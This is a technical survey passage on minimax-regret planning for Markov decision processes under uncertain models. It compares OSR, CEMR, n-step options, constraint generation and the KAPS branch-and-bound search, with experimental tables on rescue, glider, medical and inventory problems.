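Ahmed and colleagues compared these methods on two problems, using 15 models for planning and 250 for measuring maximum regret. In disaster rescue, the planner crosses a grid of 9 to 100 cells with obstacles and rewards in uncertain places. In inventory control, a shop with room for 2 to 30 items decides how much to order before it knows the demand, which is independent across steps. They stopped each program after an hour and used the best policy found by then. For OSR, they ran ten starting policies and kept the best result.

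The table gives maximum regret, with the running time in brackets. "Limit" means that the program ran for the full hour. The CEMR results come from a mixed-integer program on the grids and from the backward calculation for the shop.

| Problem | OSR | CEMR | Regret, randomised policy | Regret, deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 cells | 1.75 (2 s) | 2.35 (2 s) | 1.85 (46 s) | 2.27 (0.1 s) |
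| Grid, 16 cells | 1.88 (5 s) | 2.15 (812 s) | 1.96 (1,618 s) | 2.02 (2,888 s) |
| Grid, 36 cells | 1.63 (26 s) | 1.75 (2,908 s) | 1.66 (limit) | 1.87 (limit) |
| Grid, 100 cells | 1.41 (328 s) | 1.44 (limit) | 1.43 (limit) | 1.53 (limit) |
| Shop, 4 items | 0.18 (2 s) | 0.21 (under 0.1 s) | 0.22 (10 s) | 0.22 (10 s) |
| Shop, 15 items | 0.88 (22 s) | 0.92 (1 s) | 0.95 (787 s) | 1.03 (limit) |
| Shop, 30 items | 1.76 (124 s) | 1.87 (24 s) | 2.01 (limit) | 2.01 (limit) |

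The paper concludes that optimising the substitutes works better than approximating regret directly. The results for OSR support this, as its maximum regret was 1 to 5 percent below that of the randomised program on all nine grids and 3 to 19 percent below it on the seven shop sizes. However, the OSR algorithm minimises true maximum regret on the list, one time step at a time, so it is better understood as a faster way of searching for a low-regret policy than as a different objective. The competing programs had to approximate products, rule out randomising, or stop before they finished.

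CEMR beat the randomised program on six of the seven shop sizes but lost to it on all nine grids. The shop probably suits it because ordering too much or too little costs money almost at once, whereas on a grid the reward may be several moves away. In the 2013 experiments, the maximum regrets of policies that minimise regret did not correlate with those of policies that minimise CEMR, and the authors could not explain why.

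The starting policy made little difference to OSR in these problems. Over 500 random starts on the grids, the standard deviation of the maximum regret was around 0.01, and most of the improvement came in the first five or six passes.

Ahmed and colleagues also compared both substitutes with the worst-case policy by average profit over 10,000 simulated runs. Each run covered 20 periods in a shop that could hold 50 items. The substitutes earned much more, because a worst-case planner prepares for the lowest demand in every period and orders little. The advantage shrank as costs rose relative to revenue, since ordering little is then closer to the right decision.

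Later studies have mostly used CEMR as the baseline from this work, and it did poorly in the tests of Rigter and colleagues. Neither they nor Lutz and colleagues tested OSR, although it did better than CEMR in 2017. They may have left it out partly because OSR needs a fixed horizon and a policy that can change at each step. With a stationary policy, changing the action in a state affects every later visit to that state, so the cost is no longer linear in the change.

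## How do n-step options handle coupled uncertainty?

The mixed-integer programs of Ahmed and colleagues keep one model for the whole run, which makes them accurate but slow. Rigter and colleagues apply a recursion to regret that is fast because it solves one state at a time, but it lets the opponent change the model at every step. Their n-step options are a compromise. The planner commits to a policy for the next $n$ steps, the opponent then picks one model for all of those steps, and the process repeats from the state reached.

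The opponent therefore has to respect every link between states that the run visits in the same block of $n$ steps, but it can still break links between blocks. If an underwater glider heads north and then east, an opponent with $n=1$ may choose the worst current of the day separately for each move. With $n=2$, it must use the current of the same hour for both moves. Teaching slides on the website of PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models, call this weaker assumption "n-step rectangularity".

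### Treating a block of steps as one action

An n-step option consists of a start state, a policy, a set of goal states and a number of steps $n$. The planner follows the policy until $n$ steps have passed or the run reaches a goal. For any given model, we can calculate the probability that an option ends in each state. In an example from the PRISM slides, a move north succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the glider in place, while a move south always succeeds. A glider that follows the option "north from the first cell, south from the second" is back in the first cell after two steps with probability 0.84 and in the second with probability 0.16.

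Each model on the list then becomes a new MDP, the n-step option MDP. It has the same states as the original, but its actions are options. Write $T_M(s,o,s')$ for the probability that option $o$, started in $s$, ends in $s'$ under model $M$, and $V^n_M(s,o)$ for the expected cost during the block. The cost of the option is

$$g_M(s,o)=V^n_M(s,o)+\sum_{s'}T_M(s,o,s')\,V^*_M(s')-V^*_M(s).$$

This extends the gap from the regret Bellman equation to a whole block. It is the extra expected cost of following the option for $n$ steps and behaving optimally afterwards. If we add up the single-step gaps instead, the optimal values of the states inside the block cancel because they all come from the same model, leaving only the values at the two ends.

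Rigter and colleagues prove that planning against an opponent who may change the model every $n$ steps is the same as finding the worst-case policy in this new problem. The planner can therefore use robust value iteration:

$$R(s)=\min_{o}\max_{M\in\mathcal{U}}\Big[\,g_M(s,o)+\sum_{s'}T_M(s,o,s')\,R(s')\Big].$$

In the independent running example, every run ends within two steps. With $n=2$, a single block covers the whole run, so the opponent must pick one of the eight models and keep it. The value of each option is then its true maximum regret.

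| Block length | Best option without randomising | Its value | Best value with randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n=1$ | "direct" | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| $n=2$ | "go on", then A (or B) | 1 | 0.5 |

With $n=1$, "go on, then A" had a value of 1.5 because the opponent could block route B for the first step and clear it for the second. With $n=2$, the opponent can no longer make this switch, and the planner finds the true optimum of 1, or 0.5 if she may toss a coin. A larger $n$ therefore helps even when the unknowns are independent, although Rigter and colleagues introduced $n$-step options for coupled uncertainty.

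Blocks can be useful without covering the whole run. In the ten-state example from the section on rectangularity and regret, continuing to the end has a true maximum regret of 1. The one-step recursion gives it a value of 10, so the planner leaves at once, which has a value of 9.5. With longer blocks, the opponent can gain at most 1 per block instead of 1 per step, and the value of continuing falls to 5 for $n=2$, to 2 for $n=5$ and to 1 for $n=10$. Blocks of two steps are therefore enough for the planner to choose correctly.

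### The algorithm

Algorithm 1 of Rigter and colleagues applies the recursion as follows:

1. Solve every model on the list as an ordinary MDP. This gives $V^*_M(s)$ for every state and model.
2. Set $R(s)=0$ for every state.
3. Start a sweep through the states, and set the largest change so far, $\Delta$, to zero.
4. Take the next state $\bar s$ and save its current value $R(\bar s)$.
5. Find the option with the lowest worst-case value from $\bar s$, using the current values of $R$ for the states where the block may end. Make the result the new $R(\bar s)$.
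6. Store that option as the planner's choice in $\bar s$.
7. If $R(\bar s)$ has changed by more than $\Delta$, set $\Delta$ to the size of the change. Go back to step 4 until every state has had its turn.
8. Stop if $\Delta$ is below a small tolerance. Otherwise, start another sweep.

Each new value replaces the old one immediately, so updates later in the sweep use it. In the running example with $n=2$ and no randomising, the first sweep gives $R(s_0)=1$ and $R(s_1)=1$. The option from $s_0$ lasts until the run ends, so $R(s_1)$ never affects $R(s_0)$. The second sweep changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

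As in the one-step version, the algorithm adds a small constant $\kappa$ to the cost of every option so that the values converge. The result approaches the exact solution of the game as $\kappa$ shrinks, but the upper bound on the number of updates grows with $1/\kappa^2$.

Once the values converge, the planner has one option for each state. During a run, she looks up the option for the current state, follows it for $n$ steps, and then looks up the next one. She may need to randomise her actions within an option, but she does not need to randomise between options, because the opponent chooses its model after seeing the option.

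### The problem solved at each state

Step 5 is the hard part, since there are usually far too many options to compare one by one. Rigter and colleagues in effect solve the regret program of Ahmed and colleagues for an undiscounted run that starts in $\bar s$ and lasts $n$ steps, with one change. Ending the block in state $s$ now has a cost, which in model $i$ is

$$V_{i,n}(s)=V^*_i(s)+R(s).$$

This is the optimal cost from $s$ in the opponent's current model, plus the regret the planner still expects from later blocks, where the model may be different. The original keeps the costs during the block and the values after it in separate variables, but adding them gives the same answer.

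With $n=1$, the program multiplies the policy's probabilities only by known numbers, so it is linear even when the planner may randomise. With longer blocks, the program again contains products of unknowns, which Rigter and colleagues handle with the techniques of Ahmed and colleagues. The result is exact for deterministic options and approximate for randomised ones, for which the experiments approximated each square with only three break points.

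The program has to represent every state that the run could reach from $\bar s$ during the block, in every model. If each state can lead to $k$ others, there may be $k^n$ of them at the end, so the size of the program is of the order of

$$|A|\cdot N\cdot n\cdot k^{n},$$

where $N$ is the number of models. The time to solve a mixed-integer program can in turn grow exponentially with its size. The total number of states does not appear here. It affects only how many programs the planner has to solve, so the method suits large problems with short blocks better than small problems with long ones.

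On a grid, many paths lead to the same cell, so the number of reachable states grows more slowly than $k^n$, but the number of options still grows very quickly. If a robot can move in eight directions, it can be in up to 9 cells after one step and 25 after two. From a single cell, it then has 8 deterministic one-step options, about $10^9$ two-step options and about $4\times10^{31}$ three-step options. A solver can rule out most of these without checking them individually, but the programs become too complex for long blocks, which Rigter lists among the method's limitations.

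### An upper bound on regret, and how loose it can be

As with the one-step recursion, a policy's value in the game is at least its true maximum regret over the list, for any block length. So if the algorithm solves every program exactly, $R(s_0)$ is an upper bound on the maximum regret of the policy it returns.

The distance between the two is harder to control. For $n=1$, the error bound from the section on rectangularity and regret is $(\delta_C+2\delta_{V^*}+2\delta_T C_{\max}H)H$. Its proof adds up what the opponent can gain at each step by switching models. The cost of the action can change by up to $\delta_C$, and the optimal values of the current and next states can each change by up to $\delta_{V^*}$. The switch can also move a probability of up to $\delta_T$ towards worse states, which affects both the optimal cost and the planner's regret from there. Each of these is at most $C_{\max}H$,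 the highest expected cost of a step times the expected number of steps. The proof then assumes that the opponent makes all of these gains at each of the $H$ steps.

The bound is usually too large to be useful. For a ten-step journey across the disaster rescue grid described below, where swamps and obstacles may be in different places in different models, plausible figures are $\delta_C=1.2$, $\delta_T=0.75$, $C_{\max}=1.7$ and $\delta_{V^*}=1$, which give a bound of 287. But the planner's expected cost, and therefore her regret, is at most $1.7\times10=17$ in any model. Even if the models were nearly identical, with $\delta_C=0.01$, $\delta_T=0.01$ and $\delta_{V^*}=0.1$, the bound would be 5.5. It also does not tighten as $n$ grows, so it cannot help the planner choose a block length.

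Rigter and colleagues prove a separate result about longer blocks. If the planner multiplies $n$ by a whole number $k$, the lowest value that she can guarantee in the game stays the same or falls:

$$\min_{\pi^{n}}\max_{\sigma^{n}}\ \text{reg}(s_0,\pi^{n})\;\ge\;\min_{\pi^{kn}}\max_{\sigma^{kn}}\ \text{reg}(s_0,\pi^{kn}).$$

The policy $\pi^n$ is made of n-step options, and the opponent $\sigma^n$ may change the model every $n$ steps. Minimax regret is no higher with $n = 6$ than with $n = 2$, for two reasons. An opponent who can switch every two steps can do everything that an opponent who can switch every six steps can do. The planner can also imitate three two-step options in a row with one six-step option.

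The result covers only longer blocks whose length is a multiple of the shorter one's, because other longer blocks can separate states that the shorter one keeps together. Suppose a planner can take a train at a cost of 1.1 or follow a road. The road is straight and free for two steps, then forks twice in a row. At each fork, the right-hand branch costs 0.6, and the left-hand branch costs 0 if it is clear and 1 if it is blocked. Exactly one of the two left-hand branches is blocked, which gives two possible models. The lowest possible cost is 0.6 in both. Always turning left costs 1, for a regret of 0.4, and taking the train has a regret of 0.5. No deterministic policy does better than always turning left.

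| Block length | Where the forks fall | Value of always turning left | Planner's choice | True maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | different blocks | 0.8 | train | 0.5 |
| 2 | same block | 0.4 | road | 0.4 |
| 3 | different blocks | 0.8 | train | 0.5 |
| 4 | same block | 0.4 | road | 0.4 |

When the forks fall in different blocks, the opponent can close the left-hand branch both times. Going from two steps to three therefore makes both the bound and the policy worse.

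Even doubling the block length can lead to a worse policy, because the bound may fall further for a poor policy than for a good one. Suppose we replace the train with a second road like the first, except that a blocked left-hand branch costs 1.1 instead of 1, so always turning left has a regret of 0.5. The forks are at steps 2 and 3 on the first road and at steps 3 and 4 on the second. With $n=1$ the two roads have values of 0.8 and 1, and the planner correctly picks the first. With $n=2$ the values are 0.8 and 0.5, so she picks the second. Her guarantee improves from 0.8 to 0.5, but her true maximum regret rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

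### What the options can remember

The proof that the planner can imitate several short options with one long option assumes that an option may depend on everything that has happened since it started. However, Rigter and colleagues let the algorithm's options depend only on the current state and the number of steps since the start of the block, to keep the optimization programs small.

The guarantee still holds when the planner goes from $n=1$ to any longer block. A one-step option depends only on the current state, so a longer option that depends on the state and the step can reproduce a sequence of them. The guarantee can fail when the planner goes from $n \geq 2$ to a longer block, because each new option also depends on the state where it starts, which a longer option would have to store.

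For example, suppose a run reaches state $u$ or state $v$ after two steps, with equal probability. In one model, $u$ leads to a fork where route A is free and route B costs 1, while $v$ leads to the end at no cost. In the other model, $v$ leads to the fork, where B is free and A costs 1, and $u$ leads to the end at no cost. With $n=2$, the planner starts a new option in $u$ or $v$, so she can take A if she came from $u$ and B if she came from $v$. She then has no regret in either model, and the value is zero. A four-step option in the algorithm has to treat every arrival at the fork alike, so its best value is 0.25 if it may randomise and 0.5 if it may not. Doubling the block length therefore raises the bound, because the planner no longer remembers whether she came through $u$ or $v$.

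The experiments used blocks of one, two and three steps. If the solver finds exact solutions, the guarantee therefore covers going from one step to two or three, but not from two to three.

### Three test problems

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on three problems with coupled uncertainty.

In the medical treatment domain, a patient's health is a number from 0 to 19, and a doctor chooses one of three treatments each day. A treatment can raise or lower health by up to three points. In every model, each treatment has the same most likely outcome at a given health level, but random noise makes the exact probabilities differ, as they might between patients with different underlying conditions. The only cost depends on health on the last day. It is 0.05 for each point below 19, plus 2 if health has fallen to 0. The experiments use 250 generated problems with 15 models each.

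**Disaster rescue.** A robot crosses a grid, moving in any of eight directions. A move reaches the intended square with probability 0.8 and each of the two squares beside it with probability 0.1, unless an obstacle is in the way. An ordinary square costs 0.5 to enter and a swamp costs between 1 and 2. The robot knows which regions contain a swamp or an obstacle, but not on which square, and each model places one somewhere in each region. The squares in a region are therefore coupled, much like the landslide in the running example, because a swamp on one square is not on the others. The experiment used 25 random problems for each grid size, again with 15 models.

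The underwater glider problem is the Norwegian Sea example from the first section, with one model for each of twelve hourly forecasts for 1 May 2020. The glider moves at 0.6 metres per second relative to the water and can take one of twelve headings at each step. Entering a 500-metre-wide cell costs between 0.8 and 1, plus 3 in shallow water with strong currents. The experiment used 25 random problems of each size. One step lasts 800 seconds, so a block of three steps lasts 40 minutes. The real current would hardly change within a block, but the opponent can still replace the morning current with the evening one when the next block starts.

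For the medical and rescue problems, the authors chose the 15 models with the entropy rule of Ahmed and colleagues. They compared their method with these alternatives:

- CEMR, the substitute for regret that counts only immediate losses, which they also extended to n-step options
- the worst-case policy from robust value iteration
- the mixed-integer program for the best stationary deterministic policy
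- the optimal policy for a single model with averaged costs and probabilities
- the optimal policies of the individual models, keeping the one with the smallest maximum regret over the list

They reported a method only if it took less than 600 seconds on average. To compare problems of different sizes, they divided each policy's maximum regret by that of the worst policy any method found for the same problem. A score of 0.5 therefore means half the maximum regret of the worst policy. Adding a very bad method to the comparison would lower the scores of all the others.

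They then calculated the maximum regret of the same policies on 100 new models. For the glider, they made the new models by interpolating between the hourly forecasts and adding a little noise to the currents.

### What longer blocks achieved

Each table cell gives the average score on the models used for planning, followed by the score on the 100 new models. The rescue and glider figures are averages over all problem sizes, so they include only methods that stayed within the time limit on every size. "Simple baselines" gives the range of scores for the worst-case policy, the averaged model and the best single-model policy.

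| Method | Medical | Rescue | Glider | Time, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, deterministic, $n=1$ | 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.59 / 0.72 | 5 s |
| Regret, deterministic, $n=2$ | 0.54 / 0.64 | 0.34 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.68 | 21 s |
| Regret, deterministic, $n=3$ | 0.50 / 0.63 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 78 s |
| Regret, randomised, $n=1$ | 0.53 / 0.57 | 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.56 / 0.68 | 5 s |
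| CEMR, deterministic, $n=1$ | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.81 / 0.85 | 4 s |
| CEMR, deterministic, $n=2$ | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.81 | 20 s |
| CEMR, deterministic, $n=3$ | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.70 / 0.76 | 67 s |
| CEMR, randomised, $n=1$ | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.83 | 4 s |
| Simple baselines | 0.56–0.64 / 0.68–0.72 | 0.58–0.66 / 0.63–0.68 | 0.57–0.68 / 0.69–0.76 | 0.4–103 s |

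Longer blocks lowered the maximum regret in all three problems. With deterministic options on the planning models, going from one step to three reduced the score by 17 percent in the medical problem, 15 percent for the glider and 48 percent in disaster rescue. Each extra step made the medical calculation take about four times as long, but the number of options grew much faster. From a typical health level, there are 3 deterministic options of one step, 6,561 of two steps and about $10^{10}$ of three.

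On the planning models, the one-step method with deterministic options did not clearly beat the best simple baseline in any of the three problems, and in the medical problem a baseline was significantly better ($p=0.019$). With three steps, the method beat every simple baseline on the planning models in all three problems. The advantage over the baselines therefore comes from longer blocks or from randomising. On the new glider models, the three-step method's lead over the best baseline was no longer clear ($p=0.093$).

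The mixed-integer program for stationary policies also performed well, but it was slow and found no solution to the medical problem within the time limit. On the problems the program could solve, n-step options did better once the blocks were long enough. Rigter and colleagues attribute this to the options' limited memory. An option can take different actions in the same state at different steps of a block, which a stationary policy cannot do.

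Rigter and colleagues recommend deterministic options with larger $n$, because randomised options become slow as the blocks get longer. When computing time is limited, however, randomising at every step is the better first choice. In their experiments on the new medical models, the randomised one-step version had the lowest regret of all the methods, 0.57 compared with 0.63 for three-step deterministic options ($p<0.0001$), and took 5 seconds instead of 78. In disaster rescue, three-step options had lower regret, by about 0.06 on the planning models and 0.04 on the new ones. On the new glider models, the difference was not significant.

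In the medical problem, the improvement from one step to three fell from 17 percent on the planning models to 7 percent on new ones, while in disaster rescue it fell only from 48 to 42 percent. The likely explanation is that the links between states in disaster rescue are real, because every model has one swamp in each region. In the medical problem, the noise is drawn separately for each health level, so a patient's response at one level gives no information about the response at another. The 15 planning models still link the levels, but only because they contain 15 of the infinitely many possible combinations. Longer blocks make the planner rely on these accidental links, which do not hold in the new models.

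The scores are only meaningful for comparing methods on the same set of models. They don't measure how much worse a policy became on new models, because the worst policy for each problem also had a different regret on those models.

CEMR had the highest regret in almost every comparison and came close to the worst possible score in the medical problem. Costs there arise only on the last day, so immediate costs give almost no information about which treatment to choose before then. Longer options did not help much, because even three steps cover only part of the week. In disaster rescue, where every step has a cost, three-step options reduced CEMR's score from 0.84 to 0.52, which was better than all the simple baselines.

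### Larger problems

The method needs a list of states and has to solve an optimisation problem for each one, which rules out most robots with continuous positions and speeds. Rigter suggests replacing these calculations with reinforcement learning. For a robot arm, the unknown might be the friction between the hand and an object. A neural network could first learn the optimal cost of each action for many friction values, with friction as an extra input. A final policy could then learn to keep the largest gap small at each step.

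This would bring back the weakness of the one-step method, because friction could change at every step in the calculation, although in reality it stays roughly constant. Rigter leaves open whether a learned policy could also work in blocks of several steps, with friction fixed within each block, and whether this would do better than methods that train directly against the worst case.

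## Can minimax regret be solved exactly, and do several policies help?

The mixed-integer programs often stop before proving their answer optimal, and n-step options only give an upper bound on regret. Planners can do better when only the costs are uncertain, or when the uncertainty set is a short list of models and the policy must be deterministic. They can also prepare several policies and choose between them later. Two policies often have much less regret than one, but only if the planner can find out which to use.

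### Uncertain costs: adding constraints as they are needed

When only the costs are uncertain, a policy's regret in each model is linear in how often it takes each action, so the planner can find the best randomised policy with the linear program from the section on rectangularity and regret. However, the program needs one constraint for each corner of the set of possible costs, and there are usually too many corners to list.

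Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2009, avoid listing the corners. Their method, called constraint generation, works as follows:

1. Solve the linear program with only the constraints collected so far. This gives a policy and its largest regret $z$ over the collected cost functions.
2. Find the policy's maximum regret over the whole set, and the cost function that causes it.
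3. Stop if the maximum regret equals $z$. Otherwise, add a constraint for that cost function and go back to step 1.

Leaving out constraints can lower $z$ but not raise it, so the minimax regret lies between $z$ and the maximum regret of the current policy. If the planner stops early, the gap between these two values bounds how far her policy's maximum regret is from optimal.

In the independent running example, suppose the method starts with the policy "direct", which has a maximum regret of 1.2, for instance in model 6, where only route A is clear. With a constraint for model 6 alone, the best policy is to go on and take route A, which gives $z=0$. The true maximum regret of this policy is 1, in model 7, where only route B is clear. With constraints for models 6 and 7, the linear program gives the coin toss and $z=0.5$. The coin toss also has a maximum regret of 0.5 over all eight models,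 so the method stops after using two of the eight corners.

Step 2 is the hard one because the opponent picks both the costs and a rival policy, so the program has to multiply the rival's unknown visits by unknown costs. Regan and Boutilier use a mixed-integer program with an integer variable for each state-action pair. Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard even when only the costs are uncertain, so some step has to be slow when there are many corners.

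Regan and Boutilier considered solving the problem one step at a time, as in worst-case planning, but rejected this because the opponent could then choose the costs separately at each stage. The one-step recursion of Rigter and colleagues is inexact for the same reason.

In tests on random problems, the gap between the two bounds shrank quickly at first, but the exact method was practical only for small problems. Dropping the whole-number requirement made step 2 much faster, but the method may then stop before it reaches the optimum. The resulting minimax regret was well under 10 percent off on average.

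This work aimed to find out what a user wants with as few questions as possible. After each solution, the method asks whether one cost is above or below the middle of its range. It picks the cost whose range width, multiplied by the number of visits by either the planner's policy or the rival, is largest. On problems with 50 unknown costs, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average. About 68 percent of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the ranges, remained. Most of the unknown costs did not matter because no good policy depended on them.

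### Limiting the opponent to useful rivals

For any costs the opponent chooses, its best rival policy is optimal for those costs. It therefore needs to consider only the non-dominated policies, those optimal for at least one cost function in the set. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) uses this to replace the mixed-integer program with one small linear program for each non-dominated policy. Fixing the rival leaves only the costs unknown, so the program no longer contains products of unknowns.

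In the independent running example, the non-dominated policies are "direct", "go on, then A" and "go on, then B". To check the coin toss, the planner finds the costs that most favour each of these policies over it. "Direct" has its largest advantage when it costs 0.5 and both routes are blocked, and each of the others does when only its own route is clear. The coin toss costs 0.5 more than the favoured policy in all three cases, so its maximum regret is 0.5.

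To find these policies, the method starts with a policy that is optimal for some cost function. It changes a single decision and uses a linear program to look for costs under which the changed policy has a lower cost than every policy found so far. If such costs exist, the optimal policy for them is added to the set. Regan and Boutilier prove that the set is complete once no single change to any member leads to a new policy.

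On random problems with three to seven states and five actions, this approach took about a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version. Whether it works on larger problems depends on how many policies are non-dominated. The number of states has little effect on this count. When costs depended on two yes-or-no features, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of non-dominated policies from 3.5 to 11.3. The number of unknown cost parameters matters much more, as the results for 64-state problems show.

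| Unknown cost parameters | Average number of non-dominated policies | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A planner can also work with a subset of the policies. If, for any costs in the set, the cheapest policy in the subset costs at most $\epsilon$ more than the optimum, then the maximum regret of the resulting policy is at most $2\epsilon$ above the minimax regret. On problems with 256 states and six cost parameters, 500 policies were enough to bring the error in minimax regret below 2 percent. Finding them took almost two hours, but each regret calculation then took less than half a second.

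To know $\epsilon$, the planner has to find the costs for which the subset is worst. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier divide the possible costs into regions according to which policy in the subset has the lowest cost. Within a region, that policy's cost is linear and the lowest achievable cost is concave, so the difference is largest at a corner. The method solves an ordinary MDP at each corner and adds the optimal policy for the worst one.

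The method was tested on a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands, where a caregiver has to say how undesirable delays and intrusive prompts are. There were 12 unknown cost parameters, and the subset contained less than 5 percent of the non-dominated policies. With a fixed subset, the bound on regret stopped falling at about 18 percent of its starting value after roughly 40 questions. When the method used the time between questions to drop policies that the answers had ruled out and add new ones, it reached the optimal policy after about 60 questions.

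### What uncertain transitions change

Constraint generation relies on averaging the visit frequencies of two policies to get those of a third, whose regret in each model is at most the average of their regrets. This no longer works for stationary policies when transitions are uncertain. Suppose a planner goes left or right and may then reach a fork, where she takes route A or route B. In one model only going left leads to the fork, and in the other only going right does. One policy goes left and takes A at the fork, while another goes right and takes B. Averaging their visit frequencies gives a planner who always takes A at the fork in the first model, because only the first policy gets there, and always takes B in the second. No stationary policy can do both without knowing the model.

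The opponent's side of the problem also changes, since the largest regret may no longer be at a corner, as the retry example showed. When the uncertainty set is a finite list, this difficulty disappears because the planner can check every model. She still has to find one policy for all of them, and the averaging trick does not help.

### Searching the policies directly

Lutz and colleagues therefore search the policies themselves with KAPS, an algorithm that finds the best deterministic stationary policy for a finite list of models. With 100 states and eight actions there are about $2\times10^{90}$ such policies, too many to check one by one, so KAPS uses branch and bound. It repeatedly splits the policies into groups and discards any group that cannot contain a better policy than the best one found so far.

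Each group consists of the policies that satisfy some restrictions, such as "take action $a$ in state $s$" or "never take it". To bound the regret of a group $G$, KAPS solves each model as an ordinary MDP with only the allowed actions. If $V_M^G(s_0)$ is the lowest cost that the restrictions allow in model $M$, no policy in the group can have a maximum regret below

$$\max_{M\in\mathcal{U}}\big[\,V_M^G(s_0)-V_M^*(s_0)\,\big].$$

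The bound is valid because it lets the planner use a different policy in each model, as if she knew which one was true.

KAPS also needs a good policy early, since it compares every bound with the best regret found so far. To find one, it averages the costs and probabilities of all the models and solves the averaged model. In the independent running example, the average costs are 0.85 for "direct" and 0.5 for each route, so the first candidate policy is to go on and take a route, say A. This policy has a maximum regret of 1.

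The search then splits the policies at $s_0$. Those that take "direct" have a bound of 1.2, so KAPS discards them without considering their choices at $s_1$. Those that continue to $s_1$ have a bound of 0.5, because of model 4, where both routes are blocked and "direct" has a low cost. KAPS therefore splits this group by route. The policies that take A and B each have a maximum regret of 1, so no deterministic policy does better than the first candidate.

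The bound is weak at first because it ignores conflicts between models. Until the search fixes a route, it allows the planner to take whichever route is clear. KAPS therefore splits first at the states the candidate policy visits most often, where fixing an action affects the cost most.

### How KAPS compares with other methods

Lutz and colleagues ran KAPS and several earlier methods on the 13 problems they had used to test the mixed-integer program, again with five minutes for each. Besides disaster rescue, the problems were:

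- managing the power use of a device that receives requests at an unknown rate
- maintaining a machine with unknown repair and replacement costs
- crossing a slippery frozen lake with holes in unknown places
- walking near a cliff in unknown wind
- driving a taxi in unknown weather with passengers who may change their minds

The table gives the maximum regret for eight of the 13 problems. "Best single-model policy" means the policy with the smallest maximum regret among those that are optimal for one of the models.

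| Problem | States | Models | Best single-model policy | Three-step options | Mixed-integer program | KAPS | Time for KAPS to prove optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 18 | 6 | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.92 | under 1 s |
| Cliff | 35 | 5 | 1.22 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | under 1 s |
| Maintenance | 501 | 18 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 9 s |
| Disaster rescue | 32 | 12 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 1 s |
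| Disaster rescue | 100 | 20 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 9.28 | 1.06 | not proved |
| Frozen lake | 25 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 91 s |
| Frozen lake | 64 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | not proved |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 21.3 | 38.9 | 21.3 | 12.5 | 197 s |

KAPS found the lowest regret on 11 of the 13 problems and was 0.01 above the mixed-integer program on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine, compared with three for the mixed-integer program. When it ran out of time, it still gave a range for the minimax regret. On the larger disaster rescue problem, for example, it showed that the minimax regret of a deterministic stationary policy lies between 0.91 and 1.06.

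Much of the advantage of an exact method is that it proves a policy optimal. The best single-model policy takes about a second to find and was already optimal on five of the problems, including power management and all three sizes of maintenance, but the planner could not know this without an exact method. The three-step options matched KAPS on six problems and did worse on seven. However, Lutz and colleagues ran every method in a stationary version, so the options could not take different actions in the same state at different steps of a block. Being able to do so had helped the options in the experiments of Rigter and colleagues.

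All of these figures are for deterministic policies. A randomised policy can have a much lower maximum regret, as the coin toss does in the running example, but KAPS cannot find such policies. For the maintenance problems, the restriction to deterministic policies also makes the task harder. The 18 models differ only in their costs, so a linear program with 18 regret constraints would quickly give the best randomised policy, whose maximum regret is never higher than that of the best deterministic one.

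### Preparing several policies

Lutz and colleagues designed KAPS for planners who learn the true model shortly before they act. A rescue team may survey the area before it sets out, for example. The team could then use the optimal policy for that layout, but it may not have time to train for every possible layout. It therefore prepares $k$ policies in advance and uses the best of them once it knows the layout. The aim is to find

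$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\;\max_{M\in\mathcal{U}}\;\min_{j}\;\text{reg}_M(\pi_j).$$

If $k=1$, this is ordinary minimax regret. If there are as many policies as models, the regret is zero.

In the coupled version of the running example, two policies are enough for zero regret because the planner can take route A when it is clear and route B otherwise. In the independent version, the same two policies have a maximum regret of 0.5, which occurs in model 4, where both routes are blocked and "direct" costs 0.5. Adding a third policy that takes "direct" reduces the maximum regret to zero.

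Any choice of $k$ policies divides the models into groups, with one policy for each group. KAPS therefore runs an outer search over the groupings. It places one model at a time into a group and uses the inner search to find the best policy for each completed group. Twenty models can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways and into three in about 580 million, so the outer search also needs a bound.

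The bound works because adding models to a group never lowers its minimax regret, so a group's regret is at least that of any pair in it. In the independent example with $k=2$, any deterministic policy shared by models 6 and 7 has a regret of at least 1 in one of them, because different routes are clear in the two models. Once KAPS has found the pair of policies with a maximum regret of 0.5, it can discard all 64 groupings that put 6 and 7 together. To find such pairs early, it first places the models that have the highest regret when they share a policy with some other model.

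Lutz and colleagues increased the number of policies $k$ from one to the number of models on the smallest problem of each kind. Going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, eliminating it in the power management and frozen lake problems and reducing it substantially in the other four. Further policies helped less. Because the figures for every $k$ are proven optima, the drop from one policy to two cannot result from a poor search at $k=1$. The drop may be smaller for planners who can randomise, since a single randomised policy may already have less regret than the best deterministic one.

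Two randomised policies can also achieve lower maximum regret than two deterministic ones. In the independent example, suppose one policy takes "direct" with probability 5/17 and otherwise goes on to route A, while the other always goes on to route B. The maximum regret is then 6/17, or about 0.35, instead of 0.5. The first policy hedges between models 4 and 6, and the second covers all the models in which route B is clear.

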